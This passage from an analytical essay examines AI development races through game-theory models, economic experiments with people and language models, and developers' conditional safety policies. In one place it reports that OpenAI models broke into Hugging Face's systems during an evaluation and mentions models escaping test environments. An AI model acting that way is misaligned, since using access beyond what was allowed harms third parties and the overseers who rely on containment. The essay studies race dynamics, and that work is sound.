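| **Races** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A moderate races against an unconditional racer, while an opportunist holds back. A racer therefore gains from a reputation for recklessness if its rivals are opportunists, because they let it race alone. If its rivals are moderates, it does better to hide its type, because they would race too if they knew it.

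In the earlier arms-race game, choices were strategic complements because the loss from being left behind, d, was larger than the gain from being ahead, μ. If μ is larger than d, choices are *strategic substitutes*, so a rival's racing makes racing less attractive. A player still races if c < μ + p(d − μ), where p is the probability that the rival races, but the right-hand side now falls as p rises, so fewer types race.

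Suppose opportunists' costs are spread evenly between d and μ and no developer holds back unconditionally. If 10 percent of developers are unconditional racers, about 53 percent of all developers race in equilibrium. Doubling the unconditional racers to 20 percent raises the total only to 56 percent, because the share of opportunists who race falls from 47 to 44 percent. In the corresponding population of moderates, 10 percent unconditional racers would be enough to make everyone race.

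Someone who can only talk may also have this influence. Baliga and Sjöström add an "extremist" who knows one side's true type and makes a public statement before the two sides choose. With complements, a hawkish extremist can make both sides more aggressive, since each expects the other to react. The extremist's silence also does harm, because the other side infers that the extremist may have seen no need to speak. With substitutes, only a dovish extremist has influence, and it makes its own side back down and the other side bolder. An investor or politician who publicly urges a developer to race could therefore set off a race among moderates, but not among opportunists.

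### How much danger a second racer adds

Whether AI developers are more like moderates or opportunists depends partly on how the danger grows when a second developer joins the race. A simple extension of the arms-race payoffs shows this. Leave out the private cost c, and suppose instead that a disaster would cost every developer L. Its chance is zero if nobody races, p₁ if one developer races and p₂ if both do. A developer then gains the following by racing instead of holding back:

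against a rival that restrains: μ − p₁L

against a rival that races: d − (p₂ − p₁)L

Let μ = 4, d = 6 and L = 100, and let the chance of disaster be 10 percent if both race.

| Chance of disaster if one races | Gain from racing if rival restrains | Gain from racing if rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | −5 | +5 | Assurance |
| 1% | +3 | −3 | Chicken |

In the first row, a single racer creates nearly all the danger. Its rival cannot avoid that danger by slowing down, so it races too rather than be left behind. In the second row, the rival can prevent most of the danger by slowing down, so it does. The disaster is equally bad in both rows, and equally likely if both race.

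If the danger comes from the most advanced system in the world, AI is closer to the first row. It is closer to the second if the danger comes from the number of unsafe systems in use, or if two racers push each other to cut more corners than either would alone.

Baliga and Sjöström's main result, which would favour chicken for AI, seems less applicable to AI than an exception they note. They study two players who can each challenge the division of a territory, and they find complements only when conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Highly damaging conflict produces substitutes. But a player in their game who makes no challenge can always avoid conflict by conceding, whereas a developer that concedes the race is still exposed to the winner's accident. They note that if players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, highly damaging conflict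 and a large first-mover advantage could together produce complements.

### Racing ahead of safety

In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slower pace, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, only the most advanced system matters. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot affect.

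There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the *hazard*) that never falls and may rise as that firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate:

e^(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β, which is smaller, measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit.

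Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, and they concentrate on two plans. In the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race and then wait for its rival or for safety. When both firms are at the threshold, they move forward with it at speed g, which carries no risk.

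The result depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth to the firms. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, values that the economists use for illustration, the three regions are:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
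| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

A firm that slows from full speed to speed g gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival also slows down, it gets (1 − g)β back, so slowing down together is worthwhile at a lower hazard than slowing down alone.

In the middle region, the firms are in much the same position as two moderates in an assurance game. Below it, both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. People outside the firms might want one, but the model counts only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the wider losses.

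Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.3 anywhere above the threshold, and α and β stay the same. Only racing is an equilibrium when safety advances at half the firms' top speed. At 80 percent, both plans are equilibria, and at 90 percent only pacing is. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but it does more to reduce what firms give up by pacing. Patience matters when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst danger then comes late in the race.

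Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost top speed. This can happen if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, because racers then pull ahead of safety very slowly.

The outcome also depends on how far safety lags at the start. A system already above the threshold remains dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait for safety to catch up. If safety is far enough behind, the leader races forever even under the pacing plan. The model therefore gives more reason for optimism about firms that slow down before they get ahead of safety than about firms that are already far ahead of it.

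### Replacing one firm with an unconditional racer

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms respond to incentives. The conclusions below, about a field in which one firm does not, are inferences from their model rather than results from the paper.

When the unconditional racer is in the lead, it alone determines the distance above safety. A follower that holds back loses profit without lowering the risk, so it should race, however high the hazard. The same is true when the two firms are level, because a moderate that keeps up with the racer does not move the frontier any further.

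A moderate that is ahead can still do some good by slowing down. Suppose it is on the safety threshold with a lead of G. If it slows to speed g, the racer takes G/(1 − g) to catch up, and nobody is in danger until then. With a lead of 0.1 and g = 1/2, the safe period lasts 0.2 units of time. The racer then crosses the threshold and the moderate races alongside it. From then on, the frontier is G closer to safety than it would have been without the slowdown.

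Slowing down permanently lowers the exponent of the moderate's profit by αG. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the moderate avoids a total exposure of λG/(1 − g). Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is the boundary of the pacing-only region. In the middle region, it is not worthwhile against a rival that is sure to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a leader with a lead of 0.1 gets 0.3396 (per unit of its initial profit rate) by slowing down until such a rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once.

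The leader may not know its rival's type, and it can't tell from watching, because under the pacing plan a moderate follower also races until it has caught up. With the same numbers, slowing down for a moderate, which would then pace, is worth about 0.370 to the leader. If its only options are to slow down at once or race on, the leader should slow down when it thinks the rival is more than 17 percent likely to be a moderate. This trust threshold is low because the leader loses little if it slows down for an unconditional racer by mistake. With a lead of more than about 0.29, however, racing on is better than slowing down at once, even if the rival is certain to be a moderate.

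Firms that start level can test each other at even lower risk. Each can pace at first and start racing only if the other does. If each sees the other's progress immediately, it loses almost nothing by waiting, so suspicion alone gives it no reason to race, though an actual racer would still end the pacing. The earlier chain of fear is therefore much weaker here, because it relied on players choosing without seeing what their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time.

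Copying the racer harms no one else in this model, because of the assumption that a follower adds nothing to the hazard. Real followers may well be dangerous too.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players in this paper, which first appeared in December 2025, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work people can. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and in a winner-takes-all race the first to deploy gets its whole value, V. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe, which costs each player K. The payoffs are:

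deploy first: πV − (1 − π)K − I

let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)K

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π. But deployment has a positive expected value for the player only when V is above [I + (1 − π)K]/π. In the range between these two values, which Tan calls the *suicide region*, players rush to deploy a system even though they expect to lose from it.

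With I = 1, π = 0.5 and K = 10, the range runs from 2 to 12. When V is 10, a player expects to lose 1 by deploying and 5 by letting its rival deploy. If K rises to 100, the range runs from 2 to 102. With a worse catastrophe, players therefore still deploy whenever V exceeds 2, but they expect to lose at more of those values. A more likely catastrophe does discourage deployment a little, because it makes the prize less certain. If π falls to 0.25, players deploy only when V exceeds 4.

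A worse catastrophe lowers the trigger only if a player thinks it is safer than its rival. Letting the rival deploy then means accepting a higher chance of catastrophe, and the trigger becomes:

[I − K(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self

Suppose a player gives itself a 50 percent chance of a safe deployment and its rival 45 percent. With K = 10, its trigger is 1 instead of 2. With K = 20, it is zero, so the player would deploy a system worth almost nothing to stop its rival. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The same formula covers the reverse case, which Tan doesn't discuss. If the player gave its rival 55 percent, its trigger would be 3 when K is 10, so a player that was more modest about its own precautions would wait longer.

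### Where the two models part

Tan and Fudenberg and Koh agree that the danger is shared. They disagree about what a player can achieve by waiting.

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A speed that firms can change at any time | A single, irreversible deployment |
| Rival's response to restraint | May hold back too | Deploys anyway |
| Effect of restraint on the danger | A leader's restraint reduces it | None |
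| Result of falling behind | Lower profits | Loss of nearly the whole prize |

The middle two rows matter most. In Tan's model, a player deciding whether to wait compares deploying now with a rival deploying now, and never considers the outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan defends this on the grounds that the race is already under way and the opponent will accelerate by default. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the situation before a race begins, where a large enough shared danger can make joint restraint stable.

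The cancellation also depends on using the same chance of safety in both payoffs, even though Tan assumes that this chance grows with research time. If the rival would deploy later, when the chance of safety had risen from 50 to 60 percent, letting it deploy first would reduce the danger. The trigger would then be 4 with K = 10 and 22 with K = 100, so a worse catastrophe would deter deployment. For the same reason, Tan's claim that smaller disasters would not slow the race seems too strong. A small disaster could delay a rival, or convince each player that the other will wait.

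Racing is the best response in both models to an unconditional racer that is level or ahead. Tan in effect treats every rival as such a racer. That may describe the last days before a rival's deployment well, but it doesn't show that a race must get that far. The trust threshold also depends on the size of the prize. If being slightly behind meant losing everything, a developer that slowed down to test a rival would risk a large loss, and the low threshold found above would rise sharply.

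### When the most optimistic developer decides

A group can take too much risk even if nobody copies anybody. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who care only about the common good and who can each take a step that would affect all of them. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgement, the step happens more often than it should.

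Suppose several developers each estimate how safe a new system is and release it if their estimate is high enough. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error. If one release is enough to expose everyone, the developer with the highest estimate decides for the whole group. The table gives the average error in that highest estimate, in standard deviations, and the chance that at least one developer releases a system whose true safety is one standard deviation below the level that would justify release. These figures follow from ordinary statistics and do not come from the paper.

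| Developers | Average error of the most optimistic | Chance of a wrong release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

With five developers, a wrong release is more likely than not, even though each alone would make that mistake only 16 percent of the time. The developer that goes ahead will look reckless to the others, but it shares their aims and has only made the largest error in favor of release. Removing developers with bad motives would not help, because none of the five has them.

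Developers that read the same research will share some of their errors. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all, the average error of the most optimistic of five developers is 0.82 standard deviations, down from 1.16 if their errors were independent. The shared error remains, though, and comparing their estimates would not reveal it.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the *winner's curse*. The winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less, but a bidder who understands this can bid lower. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in agents as such, since those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. In the example with five developers, each could bring the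 group's chance of a wrong release back to 16 percent by releasing only when its estimate was about 0.8 standard deviations above the break-even point. But this works only if all five do it, and a developer sure of its own judgement is the least likely to.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage agents from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the historical record does not support the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. This is a reasonable objection to a general rule, but it is weaker for disasters that could ruin everyone, because a historical record can contain only the unilateral acts that somebody survived.

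A developer about to release a system could also treat its rivals' restraint as evidence. If four competent rivals have studied the same kind of system and decided not to release it, they may have seen a danger that the developer missed. This inference holds only if they stopped for safety reasons.

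## Experiments with people and language models

The game-theory models differ on whether rivals would copy a reckless developer or back down. Experiments can show what people do when they play similar games for small sums of real money.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people played a race that Han had earlier studied with simulated players. Each participant played a company and raced one anonymous opponent. In every round, both chose at the same time between SAFE, which moved a company forward one step, and UNSAFE, which moved it one and a half steps. They then saw each other's choice.

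Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Each player got 1 point if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

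A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk was the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, for example, a winner with three unsafe moves in nine faced a 20 percent risk.

Suppose that each player chose SAFE or UNSAFE once and kept to it. The payoffs would then average:

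| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None (racing always pays more) |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% |

Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the averages, which determine the thresholds. A player who cared only about average earnings would be an unconditional racer in the first version, a rather nervous moderate in the second and a very calm moderate in the third.

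Real participants could switch between moves, which made unsafe play more tempting than the table suggests. Against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins by half a step. Even in the 90 percent version, this carries only a 10 percent risk and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing safe.

### The planned tests

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's taste for risk to predict unsafe play. To measure this taste, they first had each participant choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

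The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent version and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent version. A winner who played unsafe at the average rate therefore had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the first version and about a one-in-two chance in the second. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play either.

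The researchers added the 10 percent version after the first results differed from their model's predictions. People played unsafe 64 percent of the time in this version, significantly more than in the other two in a simple comparison of averages. But the difference is not significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. About 69 percent of the participants in this version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so the versions differed in more than the level of risk.

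### What predicted unsafe moves

After their planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Because they chose what to examine after seeing those results, the findings are exploratory and need confirming with new participants.

The clearest predictor was the rival's last move. Its coefficient was 0.607, which means that a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A participant who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time after seeing a rival do it. (This is for someone who had just played safe and had an average position in the race.)

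Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282 that just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). They warn against reading the larger coefficient as cause and effect, and it may be too high because a rival's unsafe move is sometimes a reply to the participant's own earlier one. Allowing for each pair's general level, however, may make the smaller coefficient too low. The partners were strangers, so if some pairs were unsafe throughout, that may be partly because one partner influenced the other, and the preregistered regression leaves out that influence.

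The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play, the idea behind the paper's title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.3. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it stops being significant if the regression leaves out the participant's first move. After a participant's own unsafe move, being behind was associated with slightly less unsafe play.

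People who opened with an unsafe move were more likely to play unsafe later. Their odds of doing so were about 1.2 times as high in the fullest regression, but this effect was only marginally significant.

### Is there a reckless type?

Among players who simply react to each other's moves, contagion would look roughly like copying an unsafe rival. But each race in the experiment had only two players, and neither was a fixed racer, so it doesn't show whether a few racers could lead a larger group to race.

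Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that average unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent whichever gamble people had picked. This counts against the idea that people race because they enjoy gambling. But a single choice between small gambles is a crude measure of taste for risk, and it may be a poor guide to how a company's leaders would treat a risk to the company itself.

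The design ruled out two of the other motives for racing. The instructions gave everyone the exact risk, so nobody had grounds to underestimate the danger. A rival's setback harmed only the rival, so nobody could believe that their own victory was the only safe one. Participants could still race for gain or for love of winning, and the instructions may have encouraged the latter by telling them that they were competing for "technological supremacy".

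The persistence of first moves could reflect stable differences of this kind, or differences in what people expect of strangers. Pham and colleagues sorted the participants into four rough groups. Half opened aggressively and tended to respond to their rival's moves, and 39 percent started cautiously. Only 5.6 percent were "persisters", who tended to repeat their own moves, whether safe or unsafe. The groups overlap considerably, but they suggest that few people ignored their rival altogether.

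The experiment differs most from AI development in that the risk fell only on the participant who took it. A participant who fell behind lost the prize but was then completely safe, so the experiment can't show whether people would copy a racer or slow down if racing endangered everyone. The stakes were also tiny. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2.

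### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the race. They compared the first five rounds of 340 human records with the same rounds of 60 records from each of seven models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the human records, 56 percent of moves were unsafe. The share was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

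Most of the models played much more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into just two patterns, both of which began with both players being safe. For GPT-5-nano, 95 percent of sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since about half of its sequences fitted no common pattern.

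The models also responded differently to risk, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the risk was high, which is close to the best strategy under the payoff table. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the level of risk, playing unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time in each version, so it resembled an unconditional restrainer. Two of the Gemini models always played unsafe at 10 percent, but did so less often as the risk rose. Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of what Claude Sonnet 5 would do, as it was for people, but a poor predictor for GPT-5-nano.

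A sentence in the instructions could change how the models played. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the first description to the last raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested. This suggests that the models follow such descriptions closely, not that they are inclined to take risks themselves. Researchers can therefore easily create a reckless player by changing the description.

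Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the OpenAI models:

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano, unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

There is no steady trend with group size. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe in these races than against a single rival, but the two sets of races were not matched, so the number of rivals may not explain the difference.

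All the players in a race were copies of the same model, so these results don't show how mixed groups behave, which matters most for the question of a reckless minority. A natural next experiment would put one player described as a risk-taker among four cautious ones and count how many of the four changed their play.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do much better, but their sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

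### Striking first out of fear

Hobbes argued that moderates attack because they fear being attacked. Several experiments test this by letting players gain only safety from an attack. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) found in *Preemptive strike* that the mere presence of a possible attacker led a significant share of participants to strike first. In a later study with 176 participants, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), fear again led to attacks between groups, but spite did not.

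In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players accumulated earnings over many rounds, during which either could "deactivate" the other. A deactivated player lost its earnings and could no longer strike back. The experiment found no purely nasty players, but players strongly feared them. In some conditions, up to 80 percent of players deactivated the other player.

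In *Arms Races and Conflict*, a 2019 University of Nottingham discussion paper, Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to this game. The players were 228 students at Monash University, who stayed in the same pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, players earned a few dollars and could buy one weapon token for 1 Australian dollar. A strike cost 1.50. If the attacker had more tokens, the rival lost all past earnings from the game's lotteries and 90 percent of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered these losses, and if the attacker had fewer, only the attacker did.

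Neither tokens nor strikes earned anything, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a token or struck. Abbink and colleagues ran four versions:

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both see each other's tokens | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Tokens hidden from the rival | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Tokens visible, one player starts half a token ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
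| Same head start, with a chance to trade each round | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately. Yet 82 percent of the people who bought tokens in the first two versions said afterwards that they had wanted security, and fewer than 5 percent said they had wanted to attack. These answers may be unreliable, because people have a motive to describe their own weapons as defensive. Still, the pattern fits nervous moderates, who arm because they are afraid and then strike when they safely can.

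Players struck less often when tokens were hidden, but this doesn't show that secrecy would calm an AI race. An attacker who couldn't see its rival's tokens risked ruining itself, whereas a developer that races without knowing its rivals' progress doesn't face the same penalty. The effect of the head start is more relevant, because AI developers are rarely level. A small lead seems to have been more dangerous than a large one. Of the 21 strikes in that version, 15 came when the players were half a token apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half tokens.

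A leader may also fear a rival that is catching up. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising power makes an offer, and a declining power either accepts it or fights while its chances are still good. The declining power fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising power could commit in advance, and when the two could communicate or played repeatedly.

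Companies and governments decide as groups, while most of these players decided alone. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) set individuals and three-person groups against each other in every combination. They note earlier findings that belonging to a group brings out greed. If that holds for companies, experiments with individuals may understate how readily a developer would race for gain. A board or a safety team could also restrain a frightened leader, but a group of three students has no equivalent.

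### A few bad apples

Kerr, Rumble and colleagues (2009), in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*, cite evidence that a few uncooperative members influence a group more than a similar number of cooperative ones. A conference poster by Battu and Rahwan (2023), *A Few Bad Apples Can Destroy the Reciprocal Nature of the Majority*, reports a similar imbalance among people who cooperate only if others do. It takes a few people who always cooperate to establish cooperation among them, but a few who never cooperate can destroy it, even while the constant cooperators are still there.

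This is less hopeful than the earlier calculation in which unconditional restrainers limited the damage.

People are also more likely to copy an offender they see as one of their own. In *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (2009), an actor cheated openly by claiming to have finished a task impossibly fast and leaving with the full reward. Other participants cheated more if the actor belonged to their own group and less if he was an outsider. His cheating didn't threaten anyone, so they weren't copying it out of fear. Similarly, a developer might find a respected competitor's shortcuts easier to excuse than those of a company it looks down on, but it could still lose the race to either one.

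Kerr and colleagues also tested whether the threat of exclusion could keep group members from copying uncooperative ones. The threat worked when only a few members were uncooperative but failed when many were, for instance a majority. It may have worked better in smaller groups.

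## How AI developers respond to rivals that may not hold back

People in the experiments played for a few pounds or dollars, so their choices are a weak guide to what a company would do. There is some evidence from developers themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both stated in writing how their safeguards depend on what rivals do, and in 2026 both slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

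### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under older versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower commitments that depend on competitors. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is a section on "marginal risk".

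| Clause | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It delays as needed to contain catastrophic risk, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that the risk is contained | It matches or exceeds their precautions, and delays until it can |
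| Anthropic: better practice elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match the safeguard, but does not promise to delay |
| OpenAI: marginal risk | Confirmation that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, on three conditions |

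A "highly capable" model, in version 3.0, is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

Only OpenAI's clause is triggered by a rival's recklessness, and OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done before relying on the clause. When OpenAI announced the clause, it mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system, but the framework itself covers rivals that "develop or release" one. The wider wording may make little difference in practice, because it is hard for outsiders to confirm that a rival has built a system it hasn't released.

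OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but the last condition limits how far fear of a reckless rival can lower safeguards. Suppose that safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and that a reckless developer scored 3. Any number of developers with OpenAI's rule could lower their safeguards from 8, but all of them would have to stay above 3.

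The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Five developers might each decide that lowering their own safeguards would add one percentage point to the risk, and that one point is not meaningful, but together they would add about five points.

Another passage in the framework allows OpenAI to take rivals' conduct into account without meeting any of these conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless rival raises that baseline, so the same safeguards could look sufficient sooner, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had adjusted anything.

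Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A competitor can end it just by getting close, without releasing anything or behaving carelessly. If that competitor is careful, the commitment about careful rivals might apply instead, but that one depends on every competitor. A single competitor can suspend it by failing to show that its risks are contained, even if it is careful and only keeps its evidence private. As in the earlier examples with several rivals, Anthropic could be fairly sure of each one separately and still not be sure of them all.

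No clause requires Anthropic either to delay or to race when it is level with a rival that may be careless, which is the moderate's problem in most of the models above. An April 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026) made clear that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit. It also plans to keep some safeguards whatever other developers do, such as protections against people using its models to make biological weapons. If it goes ahead largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance, must both approve.

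In the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because of racers it expected to meet, which is close to what Schaefer and Sohn's players do. But the change was to a rule about future conduct, and a company that simply found the old promise inconvenient could have given the same reasons.

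People close to the policy disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an advocate of the change points out that earlier versions already included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post says that the old text was clearly unconditional and that moving to a conditional policy is a "massive" change.

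The advocate seems right about what Anthropic was strictly bound to do, since a company can always rewrite its own voluntary policy. But the critic has the better case about the effect on rivals. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, fear cannot spread if everyone can see that one player is hard to frighten. A developer could have been that player if others believed it would stop whatever its rivals did, even if its promise had an escape clause. Announcing that its restraint depends on theirs makes that harder.

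### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response.

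OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra. The new monitoring alone needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and it did not make any of these steps depend on what rivals did.

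An unconditional racer might have done much the same, so this response may not show restraint. A company whose models have just attacked another business faces possible lawsuits, and models that escape from their test environment could also damage the company that built them. Even a company that cares only about winning the race therefore has reason to repair the fault. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level before the incident, so some of the pause was compliance with the company's own rule.

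The evidence about OpenAI's type is therefore weak. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some company is reckless. After an incident like this, a moderate would pause 90 percent of the time and a reckless company 60 percent of the time. Seeing the pause should lower the observer's estimate only to about 14 percent. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

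OpenAI's next step is just as hard to classify. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards the company would use when releasing it. If those safeguards were adequate, the release was not racing, and even an unconditional restrainer could have gone ahead with it. The release was racing if they were inadequate, however long the company had paused beforehand. Outsiders who disagree about the safeguards will therefore disagree about which type of player OpenAI is, even if they agree about what happened.

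OpenAI's decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites this decision and the pauses in training as cases in which the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that holds back a model gives up sales that a rival may take. But releasing a model that fell short of those standards might have embarrassed OpenAI or exposed it to legal claims, and the company still had other models to sell.

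OpenAI has also described its position in terms close to those of the models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable AI systems despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A moderate that needed to be 80 percent sure of its rivals' restraint would not have suspended this work. A moderate with a low trust threshold might have, and so might an unconditional restrainer.

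A company that can watch its rivals' progress needs little trust in them to pause briefly, so a short pause is weak evidence of whether it would hold back for a year.

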